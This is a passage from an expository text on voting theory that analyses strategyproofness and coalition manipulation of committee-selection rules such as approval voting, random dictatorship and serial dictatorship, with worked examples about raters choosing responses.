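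The sections give a similar limit for any k. If a section has two active components, each must fill the same number of places, s, when it wins. The two components share no response, so the section contains 2s responses. A response that always wins fills one place by itself. A strategyproof rule in which nobody dictates any section can therefore choose from at most 2k responses. With six responses and two places, a strategyproof rule under which every response can win must let somebody dictate at least one section.

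Small changes to the feasible sets can also bring the dictator back. A law of 367 BC required at least one of Rome's two consuls to be a plebeian. Suppose there are two plebeian and two patrician candidates. If the law had required exactly one consul from each class, choosing each by majority vote would have been strategyproof. The actual law also allowed both consuls to be plebeians. The number of places left for plebeians then depends on whether a patrician wins, and the four candidates form a single section with five active components.

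Ianovski and Wilson prove a related theorem for rules that elect a pair of responses, without assuming additive preferences. They require a rule to be safe from manipulation both by raters who judge a pair by its better member and by raters who judge it by its worse one. If every response can win a place and no pair of separate votes can reproduce the rule, some rater always gets her favourite among the pairs that can win.

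### Would other assumptions about preferences help?

Özyurt and Sanver (2008), in *Strategy-proof resolute social choice correspondences*, found that the impossibility still holds when the committee size is fixed, under any reasonable way of relating preferences over committees to preferences over their members. Ianovski and Wilson summarize "reasonable" as roughly meaning that a rater has clear first and second choices among the committees.

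The argument that two choices are enough relies on a theorem by Aswal, Chatterji and Sen about restricted rankings, which Roy, Sadhukhan and Sen (2021) describe in *Recent Results on Strategy-Proofness of Random Social Choice Functions*. Two options are *linked* if one possible ranking puts the first on top and the second next, and another possible ranking reverses them. Suppose we can list all the options so that the first two are linked and each later one is linked to at least two earlier ones. Then any strategyproof rule that always chooses a favourite shared by all raters must be a dictatorship.

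Committees that differ in a single response are linked. A rater who orders the responses a, b, c, d has {a, b} as her first choice and {a, c} as her second, and a rater who orders them a, c, b, d has the reverse. For four responses and two places, the list

{a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d}, {c, d}

therefore meets the condition. For example, {a, d} differs by one response from both {a, b} and {a, c}.

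Campbell and Kelly reach the same conclusion while allowing only one ranking of committees for each ranking of responses. Their raters compare committees by *leximin*, looking first at the worst member of each committee, then at the second worst if the worst members are the same, and so on. A rater who orders the responses a, b, c, d always prefers {b, c} to {a, d}, because c is better than d. With four responses, this leaves 24 possible rankings of the six committees of two, half as many as additive preferences allow. Even so, if every committee of size k can win, a strategyproof rule always picks the same rater's top k.

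Their proof begins with k = m − 1, where each committee leaves out one response and the original theorem applies. It then adds responses one at a time. If all raters put the same response last, the committee must come from the others, so by the previous step one rater is a dictator for those profiles. Most of the rest of the proof shows that the dictator is the same rater whichever response comes last.

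One reason to study leximin is that raters can rank responses instead of committees. Campbell and Kelly give the example of physicians who must allocate four kidneys among 25 patients. The physicians may be able to rank the patients, but they could hardly rank the 12,650 possible groups of four.

Letting the size vary does not necessarily help either. Under leximin, a rule cannot be strategyproof if it can select every set of some minimum size above one and sometimes selects a larger set. Even a dictatorship does not meet these conditions, because the dictator would never choose a larger set. Any further response would be worse than those she already has.

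### Choosing a committee by lottery

A random dictatorship extends easily to committees and stays strategyproof: draw one rater and select her k favourite responses.

A fairer lottery might draw a rater at random for each place and take her highest-ranked response that is still available. This spreads influence more widely but gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose there are two places and two raters, each equally likely to be drawn for each place. Rater 1 orders the responses a, b, c, d and rater 2 orders them a, c, b, d. If both are honest, a takes the first place, and the outcome is {a, b} or {a, c} with equal probability. If rater 1 instead puts b first and a second, the probability of {a, b}, her favourite set, rises to 3/4. She gains because when she is drawn first and takes b, a takes the second place whoever is drawn next.

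Roy and Sadhukhan (2021), in *Formation of committees under constraints through random voting rules*, call a lottery strategyproof if no rater can raise her chance of getting one of her j best committees by lying, for any j. They proved that every strategyproof lottery for separable preferences is a random dictatorship if there are at least three responses, the committee's size is limited, and each feasible committee wins with certainty under some preferences. Raters may have different chances of being drawn. Banning only the empty set is enough of a limit. Roy and Sadhukhan (2023), in *Committee formation under constraints through randomized voting rules on separable domains*, extend the result to restrictions other than size limits.

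For committees of fixed size, the result follows from Gibbard's work on lotteries, because separable preferences allow every ranking of those committees. The more general case needs a separate proof. Links between options are not enough to prove it, since Roy, Sadhukhan and Sen report that on some linked sets of rankings, every deterministic strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, but some strategyproof rules that use lotteries are not random dictatorships.

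A random dictatorship loses much of the benefit of choosing a committee, because one rater fills every place even when there are ten places and ten raters with different favourites. It also gives groups of raters an opportunity to manipulate. Suppose k = 2 and two raters, each with a one-half chance of being drawn, value four responses as follows.

| | a | b | c | d | {a, b} | {c, d} | {a, c} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
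| Rater 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 11 |

If both raters are honest, {a, b} and {c, d} are equally likely to win, and each rater gets 6.5 on average. If both submit {a, c} as their favourite, it wins for certain and each gets 11. The deal doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The honest lottery gives each rater, on average, half the total value of the four responses, and {a, c} is worth more than half to both because both prefer a to b and c to d.

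Roy and Sadhukhan show that deals of this kind rule out every random dictatorship in which more than one rater can be drawn, leaving only ordinary dictatorships. In their group version, a coalition succeeds if each member has some j for which her chance of getting one of her j best committees rises. In the example, each rater's chance of getting one of her two best committees rises from 1/2 to 1.

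But the deal is not self-enforcing. If rater 2 keeps to it, rater 1 can return to her honest ballot and get {a, b} half the time and {a, c} otherwise, which is worth 11.5 to her on average. Raters have the same incentive to break any deal under a random dictatorship, because whichever rater the lottery draws does best with an honest ballot. If we judge lotteries by average value, a random dictatorship is therefore coalition-proof, although not weakly group-strategyproof.

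### Strict preferences

All the theorems above about rules without chance assume that raters have strict preferences, meaning no rater is indifferent between two committees that could win. Approval preferences break this assumption. A rater who approves a and b out of four responses ranks {a, b} first, but four committees tie for second, so she lacks the clear second choice that the linking argument needs. She also cannot rank a free triple such as {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} in three levels, because each committee contains either one or two responses she approves. The impossibility results for strict preferences therefore do not determine whether a strategyproof rule exists for raters who care only about how many approved responses they get.

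## Why can a single rater not gain by lying under approval voting?

With one winner, a rater who likes a response less than one rival and more than another faces a dilemma over whether to approve it. A rater with approval preferences has no such middle response, because she wants the responses she approves to beat the ones she doesn't, and she doesn't care which of the approved ones does best.

The proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem requires a rater to rank one response between two others. In its fifth profile, rater p ranks c below a and above b, which a rater who only sorts responses into acceptable and unacceptable cannot do.

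With committees, a rater can have more than two levels of preference, but she is also indifferent more often. A committee contains between 0 and k responses she approves, so she has at most k + 1 levels of preference. With four responses and two places, approval preferences allow only 15 ways to order the six committees, all with ties. The theorem on leximin shows that having so few possible orderings is not enough by itself to avoid the impossibility results.

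### One winner

Brams and Fishburn (1978) analyzed the single-winner case in *Approval Voting*. They compared all systems in which raters mark responses without ranking them and the response with the most marks wins. These systems differ only in how many responses a rater may mark, from one under plurality voting to any number under approval voting.

One ballot *dominates* another if it gives the rater an outcome at least as good however the other raters vote, and a better one in at least one case. A sensible rater therefore chooses among the ballots that no other permitted ballot dominates. Under approval voting, these are the ballots that include all the responses she likes best and none of those she likes least. If she has only two levels of preference, the honest ballot is the only one that does this.

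Brams and Fishburn proved that approval voting is the only one of these systems that is strategyproof for all two-level preferences. Under plurality voting, a rater who likes a and b equally and dislikes c has to guess whether a or b is more likely to beat c.

When everyone has two-level preferences, the winner under honest approval voting also never loses a majority vote against another response. If more raters approve a than b, then more raters prefer a to b than prefer b to a, since those who approve both or neither are indifferent. Vorsatz proved in *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences* that in this setting approval voting is the only strategyproof rule that treats all raters alike, treats all responses alike and meets a condition on how it responds to added support.

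### Any committee size

The result extends to committees if the rule breaks ties by a fixed order of the responses. *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2014) states it for raters who value each response at either 1 or 0:

> Under AV with a fixed tie-breaking order, no ballot gets a rater more of the responses she approves than her honest ballot does.

To prove this, we hold the ballots of all raters except i fixed, and write s(x) for the number of those other raters who approve response x. Rater i adds 1 to the score of each response she approves. We say y is *ahead* of x if y has the higher score, or if their scores are equal and y comes first in the tie-breaking order. AV selects the k responses that are ahead of all the others.

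Let W be the committee that wins if rater i votes honestly, and W′ the committee that wins if she casts some other ballot. Suppose W′ contained more responses from P(i), the set she truly approves, than W does. Both committees have k members, so W′ would also contain fewer responses from outside P(i). There would then be two responses x and y such that:

- x is in P(i), and belongs to W′ but not to W;
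- y is outside P(i), and belongs to W but not to W′.

With the honest ballot, x has a score of s(x) + 1 and y has a score of s(y). Since y is in W and x is not, y is ahead of x. Any other ballot from rater i leaves x's score the same or lowers it, and leaves y's score the same or raises it, so y stays ahead. AV therefore cannot select x without also selecting y, which contradicts the assumption that W′ contains x but not y.

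In the blue-sky example, rater 4 approves a and c. AV selects the committee {a, b}, but she would prefer {a, c}. She cannot help c by leaving a off her ballot. Under AV, unlike PAV, her vote for c counts 1 whether or not she also marks a, so c stays at two approvals.

Most other committee rules lack this independence. Of the 13 rules that *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) compares, only AV is strategyproof, even in the weaker superset sense. One of the others, satisfaction approval voting, gives each rater one point to divide equally among the responses she marks. Suppose only one response can be chosen, one rater approves a and b, and another approves only c. If both are honest, c wins with one point, and a and b get half a point each. If the first rater marks only a, then a and c tie at one point, and a wins the alphabetical tie-break.

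The proof assumes nothing about the other ballots, so rater i's honest ballot is best even if all the other raters lie, and she doesn't need to know or guess how they will vote. But the proof covers only one rater changing her ballot, so several raters may still be able to gain by lying together.

The proof also requires that rater i can cast her honest ballot. In the first round of *HybridQuestion*, each language model cast exactly 100 approval votes. A model whose honest ballot contained 150 candidates would have had to leave out 50. Its votes would have had the most effect on candidates close to the cut-off, so the best choice of which 50 to leave out could have depended on how the other models voted.

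### Ties

An example with three raters and two places shows why the tie-breaking order has to be fixed. The example is from *Approximation Algorithms and Mechanism Design for Minimax Approval Voting* (Caragiannis, Kalaitzis and Markakis, 2010).

| Rater | Truly approves | Ballots if rater 2 lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a, b | a, b |
| 2 | b, c | c |
| 3 | b | b |

If everyone is honest, b has three approvals, and a and c tie for second place with one each. Suppose the rule breaks ties in favour of the least satisfied rater. For each tied committee, it counts the responses on which each ballot disagrees with the committee and takes the largest count. It then picks the committee whose largest count is smallest, and breaks any remaining tie alphabetically.

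With honest ballots, {a, b} differs from rater 2's ballot on two responses, and {b, c} differs from rater 1's ballot on two. The two committees tie, so {a, b} wins alphabetically. If rater 2 marks only c, b still has the most approvals, and a and c still tie. But {a, b} now differs from her new ballot on three responses, while {b, c} differs from no ballot on more than two, so the rule picks {b, c}. Rater 2 then gets both of the responses she approves instead of one.

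She gained by appearing less satisfied with {a, b} than she was. Her lie did not give c any more approvals. With a fixed alphabetical order, a would have stayed ahead of c.

A single rater also can't gain by lying when the order is drawn at random, as long as the draw doesn't depend on the ballots. An honest ballot is best for each possible order, so it also gives the rater the most approved responses on average.

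### When a rater likes some approved responses better than others

Suppose a rater values response a at 10, b at 6 and c at 0, and approves of both a and b. Only one response will win, and ties go to b. The other raters give a and b three approvals each and c one. If she marks both a and b, they tie at four and b wins. If she marks only a, it wins four to three, and she gets a response worth 10 instead of 6.

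The proof that a single rater can't gain by lying under approval voting only covers contests between a response she approves of and one she doesn't. It therefore doesn't rule out a gain when the contest is between two responses she approves of.

If raters may have any preferences over the responses, Gibbard's general result applies again, and some raters have no ballot that is always best. Brams and Fishburn proved that none of the systems they compared is strategyproof with three or more levels of preference. The theorem on additive preferences from the previous section leads to the same conclusion for committees.

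Under the standard definition, which Endriss uses in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*, a ballot is *sincere* if the rater prefers every response she marks to every response she leaves blank. Both {a} and {a, b} are sincere by this definition, so dropping b is a tactical choice rather than a lie.

With one winner and a fixed order for breaking ties, a rater who knows the other ballots never needs to cast an insincere one. Let x be the best response she can cause to win. If she approves x and everything she likes better, x gets its highest possible score and everything she likes less than x gets its lowest, so nothing worse than x can win.

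With larger committees, a rater's best ballot can be insincere if she is unsure of the scores. *Strategic Voting in Multi-Winner Elections with Approval Balloting* (Laslier and Van der Straeten, 2016) studies large elections in which voters have additive preferences and any vote has a tiny chance of being recorded wrongly. A voter should then approve an expected winner only if she prefers it to the strongest expected loser, and an expected loser only if she prefers it to the weakest expected winner.

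For example, suppose two responses will win, and a rater values a at 10, b at 6, c at 3 and d at 0. She expects the other raters to give b 20 approvals, d 17, a 14 and c 11. Her best ballot is {a, c}, although she likes b better than c. She leaves out b because, if b is in danger of losing its place, its most likely rival is a, which she prefers. She approves c because, if c has any chance of winning, its most likely rival is d, which she likes least. Laslier and Van der Straeten show that a rater never needs to approve one response while leaving out another she likes better if only one response wins or only one loses.

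They tested the theory on the 2011 election of Zurich's seven-member regional government, and it matched about 70% of voters' decisions on individual candidates. Those decisions weren't necessarily tactical, since an honest voter would often have made the same choice.

### Does counting approved responses describe real raters?

Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, called two-level preferences "a contrived and empirically unlikely assumption". Researchers still make this assumption, for example in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026), where voters only distinguish projects they like from projects they dislike.

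The assumption is most plausible when raters apply a pass/fail criterion, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an answer to an arithmetic problem is correct. A rater who wants as many correct answers as possible in the committee has no reason under AV to misreport which ones are correct.

It is less plausible when quality comes in degrees. A rater who scores responses from 1 to 7 for helpfulness could approve every response she scores 5 or higher, but she would still prefer a 7 to a 5. She may therefore gain by moving her cut-off, as in the example with values of 10 and 6.

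Experiments suggest that people adjust their ballots in this situation. In *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2020), 104 participants were paid according to which candidates won. With two winners, about 71% of ballots named two or three candidates. With three winners, about 62% named exactly three, according to *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019). If participants had marked every candidate they found acceptable, the number of winners would not have affected their ballots. Their adjustments did not always help them, since some of their rules of thumb were not the best available.

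Another kind of rater wants only one good response in the set. A user who needs a single working program gains nothing from a second. Counting describes her badly, because she is indifferent between one approved response and two. But AV still gives her no reason to lie. If any ballot can get her at least one approved response, the honest ballot does too, since it gets her as many as possible. (AV may still leave her with none, because it can neglect minorities.)

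The guarantee fails if a rater cares how the chosen responses fit together. Suppose that in the sky example she approves a, b and d, but a and b give the same account, and she would rather have one of them plus the experiment in d. The other raters give a five approvals and b and d three each. If she marks all three responses, b and d tie for second place, and the alphabetical order produces {a, b}. If she leaves out b, the result is {a, d}. Both committees contain two responses she approves, so she gains nothing by that count, but she prefers {a, d}.

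## How can a coalition of raters gain under approval voting?

A lone rater can't gain by lying under approval voting, but raters who coordinate can change a response's score by several points and help one another. Whether the coalition can benefit depends on how many responses are chosen and on whether every member has to gain.

### One place

When only one response is chosen (k = 1), no coalition can make every member strictly better off by changing its ballots. Suppose a wins under honest voting and the coalition wants b to win instead. A rater gets either one approved response or none, so the change benefits every member only if they all approve b and not a. Their honest ballots then already include b and leave out a. Changing those ballots can't raise b's score or lower a's, so a stays ahead of b.

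AV with one winner is therefore weakly group-strategyproof, however large the coalition. But the proof needs every member to gain. It fails if some members don't care which of the two responses wins, as in this example with five raters:

| Rater | Truly approves | Ballot under the deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a, b | b |
| 2 | a, b | b |
| 3 | b | b |
| 4 | a | a |
| 5 | a | a |

With honest ballots, response a beats response b by four approvals to three. If raters 1 and 2 stop approving a, b wins by three to two. Rater 3 then gets a response she approves, and raters 1 and 2 are as well off as before, so AV is not strongly group-strategyproof even with only two responses. Rater 3 votes honestly throughout, and only raters 1 and 2, who have nothing to gain, cast false ballots. Even a small payment to them would make all three raters strictly better off.

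Opportunities for such favours are easy to find. Suppose a wins and b comes second. A rater who approves both can drop a, and a rater who approves neither can add b. Either change cuts a's lead by one, so these raters can make b win if their number exceeds that lead. For example, if 60 of 100 raters approve a and 55 approve b, a leads by five and at least 15 raters approve both, which is enough to make b win.

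### Trading favours for two places

When raters choose two responses, the members of a coalition can all gain by supporting each other's preferred responses. Suppose seven raters choose two of the responses w1, w2, x and y, with ties broken in that order.

| Raters | Truly approve | Approved responses in {w1, w2} | Approved responses in {x, y} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | w1, x, y | 1 | 2 |
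| 3, 4 | w2, x, y | 1 | 2 |
| 5, 6, 7 | w1, w2 | 2 | 0 |

Raters 1 to 4 would all prefer {x, y}, but honest voting produces {w1, w2}. They can change the outcome in two steps:

| Ballots | w1 | w2 | x | y | Committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone is honest | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | w1, w2 |
| Raters 3 and 4 drop w2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | w1, x |
| Raters 1 and 2 also drop w1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | x, y |

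The first step replaces w2 with x. Raters 3 and 4 approve both, so the change makes no difference to them, but raters 1 and 2 gain because they approve x but not w2. The second step replaces w1 with y, which makes no difference to raters 1 and 2 and gives raters 3 and 4 a second approved response. All four now report {x, y}, and each gets two approved responses instead of one.

This is vote trading, as when legislators support each other's bills. *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) describes similar deals as transactions, in which a voter stops supporting a candidate she wants if others stop supporting one she doesn't want.

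None of the four raters can gain alone. Rater 1 would like to remove w2, but she already doesn't approve it, so she can't lower its score. If she stops approving w1, its score falls to four, tying it with x and y, and it wins the tie-break. Even with a different tie-breaking order, she would only swap one approved response for another.

Three of them can't do it either. If rater 4 stays honest, w2 still gets at least four points, from raters 4, 5, 6 and 7. Neither x nor y can get more than four, so w2 stays in the chosen set, and raters 1 and 2 still get at most one response they approve of.

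Caragiannis and colleagues stated in 2010 that AV is not weakly group-strategyproof. They called this "not hard to see" and gave no example.

### When can every member gain?

The argument for one place also covers any deal that replaces a single response. Suppose the deal replaces a with b and leaves the rest of the committee unchanged. If every member of the coalition gains, every member must approve b and not a. Their honest ballots already show this, so changing them cannot help b against a. A coalition whose members all gain under AV must therefore replace at least two responses.

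When k = m − 1, the committee leaves out only one response, so any two committees differ by a single replacement. AV is therefore weakly group-strategyproof in this case, as it is when k = 1.

For every committee size in between, three raters are enough for a successful deal. Suppose they approve {w1, x, y}, {w2, x, y} and {w1, w2}. All four responses have two approvals, and w1 and w2 win on the tie-break. If the first two raters both report {x, y}, the scores of w1 and w2 fall to one, so x and y win and each of these two raters gets two approved responses instead of one. For each extra place on a larger committee, we can add one response that all three raters approve. Adding responses that nobody approves or raters who approve nothing makes no difference.

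With two raters, no coalition can gain. Neither rater can gain alone, and the committee AV selects from honest ballots has the most approvals in total, so no other committee can be better for both. Apart from the trivial case in which every response is selected, AV is therefore weakly group-strategyproof exactly when k = 1, k = m − 1 or there are at most two raters.

### Who pays for the deal?

In the example with seven raters, each of the four traders gains one chosen response that they truly approve, and each of the other three raters loses two. The total across all seven raters falls from ten to eight.

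When a coalition gains, the other raters together lose at least as much. With honest ballots, AV picks the committee with the highest total of true approvals, so no deal can raise that total. For the same reason, a coalition of all the raters can never gain.

When the size of the set is not fixed, raters can all gain by coordinating their votes. In an example from Barberà and colleagues, three raters vote on three responses, a, b and c, and every response with at least two approvals is displayed. Rater 1 likes a and b, rater 2 likes b and c, and rater 3 likes a and c. Each dislikes the remaining response so much that she would rather display nothing than all three. If they vote honestly, each response gets two approvals and all three are displayed. The raters would all be better off submitting blank ballots, because then nothing would be displayed.

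Barberà and colleagues conclude that joint dishonesty is not always undesirable, since it sometimes corrects an inefficient result. This defence doesn't apply to approval voting with a fixed committee size if raters care only about how many of the chosen responses they approve of.

A deal may still spread the approved responses more evenly. In the blue-sky example, raters 4 and 5 can change AV's committee from {a, b} to {a, d} by falsely approving d. Raters 1, 2 and 3 then lose one approved response each and raters 6 and 7 gain one each, so everyone ends up with one. The deal among the seven raters in this section has the opposite effect, because it leaves three raters with no approved response when honest voting would give everyone at least one.

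### Would the traders keep their word?

Approval voting could still be coalition-proof, in the sense of Bernheim and colleagues, if every deal that benefited a coalition gave some members a reason to break the deal.

After the deal, each of the four traders has two approved responses in a committee of two, which is the maximum possible. So no single trader, pair or group of three can do better by changing their ballots again. This makes the deal self-enforcing, which means AV is not coalition-proof.

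Peleg and Sudhölter prove that majority votes on separate proposals are coalition-proof, and their proof shows why deals break down in such votes. A deal changes the decision on a proposal only because some members voted against their own wishes on it. Some group of these members would gain by returning to their honest votes on that proposal. Peleg and Sudhölter call such a group "regretful", and they show that the members of the smallest regretful group all gain by returning to honest ballots on every proposal.

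Under AV with two places, raters 3 and 4 gain nothing by restoring w2 to their ballots, because w2 would return to the committee in place of y, which they also approve. By contrast, when each proposal passes or fails separately, a voter can regain one without losing another.

Other definitions of a believable deal give the same result for the four traders. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *Immunity to credible deviations from the truth*, call a deal *credible* if no member can gain by casting a different ballot while the others keep to the agreement. This condition is easier to satisfy than that of Bernheim and colleagues, because it ignores cases where two or more members break the deal together.

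The deal to submit three blank ballots is credible but not self-enforcing. It is credible because no rater acting alone can get a response displayed. But raters 1 and 2 both like b, and if both approve it, b is displayed and they are better off. Neither can then gain by a further change. Barberà and colleagues show that, with more than three raters and the same threshold for every response, the only thresholds that rule out all credible deals are one approval and approval by every rater.

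AV is strategyproof, so no member of any coalition can lose by returning to her honest ballot. This is true of the four traders even though their deal is credible and self-enforcing. If rater 3 approves w2 again, the committee becomes {w2, x}. She still has two approved responses, while raters 1 and 2 fall back to one each.

So a deal under AV depends on members keeping promises they could break without losing anything. The standard definitions allow such deals because they count only a strict gain as a reason to break one. Timing can also matter. If raters 3 and 4 drop w2 first, raters 1 and 2 already have everything they want and gain nothing more by keeping their side of the deal.

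A larger coalition can succeed even if one member breaks the agreement and votes honestly. Suppose three raters approve {w1, x, y}, three approve {w2, x, y} and four approve {w1, w2}. Under honest voting, w1 and w2 each score 7, and x and y each score 6. If the first six raters all report {x, y}, the scores of w1 and w2 fall to 4. If one of the six then returns to her honest ballot, w1 or w2 rises only to 5, and {x, y} still wins. The result can change only if at least two raters from the same group of three defect.

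### Stable ballots that aren't honest

A list of ballots is a *strong equilibrium* if no coalition can change its ballots so that every member is strictly better off. Moreno and Wooders trace the idea to Robert Aumann in 1959 and consider it too demanding, because it lets a coalition upset an agreement even with a deal that its own members would not keep. A rule is weakly group-strategyproof exactly when honest ballots always form a strong equilibrium.

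In the example with seven raters, a coalition can gain by changing its honest ballots, but no coalition can gain by changing its ballots after the deal. Raters 1 to 4 already have the most they can get, so none of them would join a new coalition. Raters 5, 6 and 7 have nothing, but they can't change the result because their three votes give a response at most three points unless others support it too, and x and y each have four points from raters 1 to 4.

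The ballots halfway through the trade, when only raters 3 and 4 have dropped w2, also form a strong equilibrium. The committee is then {w1, x}. Raters 1 and 2 already have two approved responses, so they wouldn't join a coalition. Raters 5, 6 and 7 would gain only if w2 replaced x, but w2 has only their three votes and x has four. Raters 3 and 4 would gain only if w1 were removed, but w1 has five votes from the other raters. A joint deal between these two groups wouldn't work, because raters 5, 6 and 7 gain only from {w1, w2}, which gives raters 3 and 4 no more than they already have.

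Several outcomes are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on the agreements the raters make. The honest committee {w1, w2} is never stable, because whatever ballots lead to it, raters 1 to 4 can change theirs to {x, y}, and the other three can't stop them.

This argument works for any odd number of raters and any committee size. If a majority approves exactly the same k responses, each of these gets more than half the possible points and every other response gets less than half, so a majority can impose any committee. A committee can't be the outcome of a strong equilibrium if all members of some majority prefer the same alternative. Any other committee can be the outcome, because if all raters approve exactly its members, no minority can change the result and no majority agrees on a change.

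Ertemel, Kutlu and Sanver (2015), in *Voting games of resolute social choice correspondences*, study this question for a large class of rules that select sets of fixed size, with raters who have strict preferences. They characterize the outcomes of strong equilibria by a generalized version of Condorcet's principle. An ordinary Condorcet winner beats every other option in a majority vote, but the generalized version can require a different number of supporters. They note that several of their results follow from earlier theorems by Sertel and Sanver on rules with one winner, because a set can be treated as a single option.

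A strong equilibrium doesn't always exist under approval voting (AV). Suppose three raters choose four of nine responses, and each approves three that nobody else approves. Exactly one rater then approves each response in the committee. The table lists every way the committee's four responses can be divided among the raters, ignoring which rater gets which share.

| Approved responses for raters 1, 2, 3 | A division that two raters prefer | Who gains |
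| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 1 | 1 and 3 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 2 and 3 |

Two raters can impose any committee they agree on, so a new deal can replace any outcome. With honest ballots, all nine responses tie at one approval each, and the tie-breaking order determines the committee. A rater who does badly under that order has a reason to make a deal with another rater. A rater left out of that deal can then offer one of them a better one.

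### Conditions that protect groups as well as individuals

Economists have identified conditions on preferences under which every strategyproof rule is also weakly group-strategyproof. AV is strategyproof with approval preferences, but a coalition can still gain when the committee size k is between 2 and m − 2. Approval preferences therefore cannot meet any such condition for those values of k.

Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2007), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, call a collection of possible preferences *rich* if it allows a particular kind of change. Suppose a rater prefers committee W to committee V, and some possible preference ranks W alone at the top. There must then be a possible preference that does two things:

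- It ranks W alone at the top.
- It ranks V strictly above every other committee that she originally ranked level with V or below it.

On a rich collection of preferences, every strategyproof rule is weakly group-strategyproof. To prove this, suppose that V wins when everyone is honest, but a coalition whose members all prefer W to V can get W by lying. If we change the members' true preferences to the new kind, one at a time, strategyproofness implies that V still wins, because V now ranks strictly above everything it was level with or above before. Reny's proof derives monotonicity from strategyproofness in much the same way.

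But we can also start from the false ballots that made W win and replace them one at a time with honest ballots for the new preferences. W must keep winning, because if it lost after a replacement, the rater whose ballot was replaced could return to her false ballot and get W, her unique favourite. Both sequences end with the same ballots, so V and W would both have to win, which is impossible.

Rater 1 in the trade truly approves {w1, x, y}. Here V is {w1, w2} and W is {x, y}. Only the approval set {x, y} ranks the committee {x, y} alone at the top. Originally, {w1, w2} and {w2, x} each gave her one approved response. Under the new approval set, {w1, w2} gives her none and {w2, x} still gives her one. Richness requires {w1, w2} to rank strictly above {w2, x}, but it now ranks below. The first half of the proof therefore fails, and {w1, w2} does not keep winning when the traders report {x,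 y}.

A collection of possible preferences can be small and still be rich. In an example from Le Breton and Zaporozhets, locations lie on a one-way circular road, and everyone prefers places she can reach sooner. If we arrange the six committees of two from four responses around such a circle, each starting point gives one ranking, and the resulting collection of six rankings is rich. Approval preferences allow 15 rankings of the same committees, but they don't allow the changes that the proof requires.

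In *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*, Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010) proposed a different condition called *sequential inclusion*. It compares the raters who prefer W to V with one another. Rater i comes before rater j if, whenever i ranks a committee no higher than V, j ranks it strictly below W. In every pair of these raters, at least one must come before the other, and these comparisons must not form a cycle.

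Raters 1 and 3 in the trade fail this test. Rater 1 ranks {w2, x} and {w1, w2} equally, since she approves one response in each. But for rater 3, {w2, x} is as good as {x, y}, so rater 1 doesn't come before rater 3. The committee {w1, x} shows in the same way that rater 3 doesn't come before rater 1. These two committees result when only one pair has done its favour. Each is as good as the final outcome for one pair but no better than the original for the other.

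Single-peaked preferences on a line satisfy sequential inclusion, which explains why groups have no advantage over individuals when raters choose a response's length. Barberà and colleagues extended their results to rules that only need to resist manipulation by small groups.

Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When k = 1 and there are at least four responses, approval preferences violate both, but AV is still weakly group-strategyproof. For example, a rater who approves only b is indifferent between a and c, and no approval set can rank b first, a second and c third. Neither general theorem applies when k = 1, but AV's resistance to coalitions follows from comparing scores directly.

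## Can any rule resist every coalition?

Under approval voting, coalitions of raters can trade favours whenever there are at least three raters and the committee has between 2 and m − 2 places. Some other rules prevent trades in which every member gains, but they do so by giving certain raters or certain responses priority. But with six or more raters and at least three responses, no rule that respects a unanimous vote can stop raters from helping others when they gain nothing themselves.

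### Letting raters choose in turn

The simplest protection is to let one rater's ballot decide the outcome. She cannot always get the set she approves, because the committee must have k members. LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta, in *Some Results on Approximating the Minimax Solution in Approval Voting*, therefore use a *k-completion* of her ballot, a committee of k members as close to the ballot as possible. If she approves fewer than k responses, the rule selects all of them and fills the remaining places in a fixed order. If she approves more than k, the fixed order determines which of them win.

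Suppose rater 6 is the dictator in the blue-sky example, where two responses win. She approves only d, the experiment, so the rule selects d and the alphabetically first of the other responses, a. If the fixed order began with f instead, the rule would select d and the wrong answer f. Replacing f with a would then please five raters and hurt nobody. A rule is *Pareto-efficient* if no other committee is ever better for one rater and at least as good for all the others than the committee it selects. A k-completion rule may not be Pareto-efficient because it ignores everyone except the dictator.

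In 2010, Caragiannis and colleagues refined the rule so that it uses the other raters' votes too. The refined rule takes the raters in a fixed order. It keeps the committees that are best for the first rater, then narrows these to the ones best for the second, and so on. If several committees remain, a fixed order of the responses breaks the tie. Economists call this kind of rule a serial dictatorship.

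The rule can find the winners without listing any committees. An approval from the first of n raters is worth 2ⁿ⁻¹ points, an approval from the second is worth half as much, and so on down to 1 point for the last rater. The k responses with the most points win. Each rater's approval outweighs all later approvals combined. If the raters in the example choose in the order 6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, the points are:

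| Response | Points | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 | 62 |
| b | 32 + 16 + 8 | 56 |
| c | 4 + 2 | 6 |
| d | 64 + 1 | 65 |
| e | 1 | 1 |
| f | none | 0 |

The winners are d and a.

Both rules are weakly group-strategyproof. Under k-completion, a coalition can change the outcome only if it includes the dictator, who already gets as many approved responses as any committee could give her.

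Under the serial rule, the coalition member who comes first in the order cannot gain from the coalition's lies. The raters before her have not changed their ballots, so the same committees remain when her turn comes, whether or not the coalition lies. Her honest ballot gets her one of the committees she likes best among these, and the lies can only lead to another committee from the same list.

The serial rule is also Pareto-efficient. Suppose a committee V were at least as good as the winner for every rater and better for some. V would survive every round until the first rater who prefers it took her turn, and her ballot would then eliminate the supposed winner.

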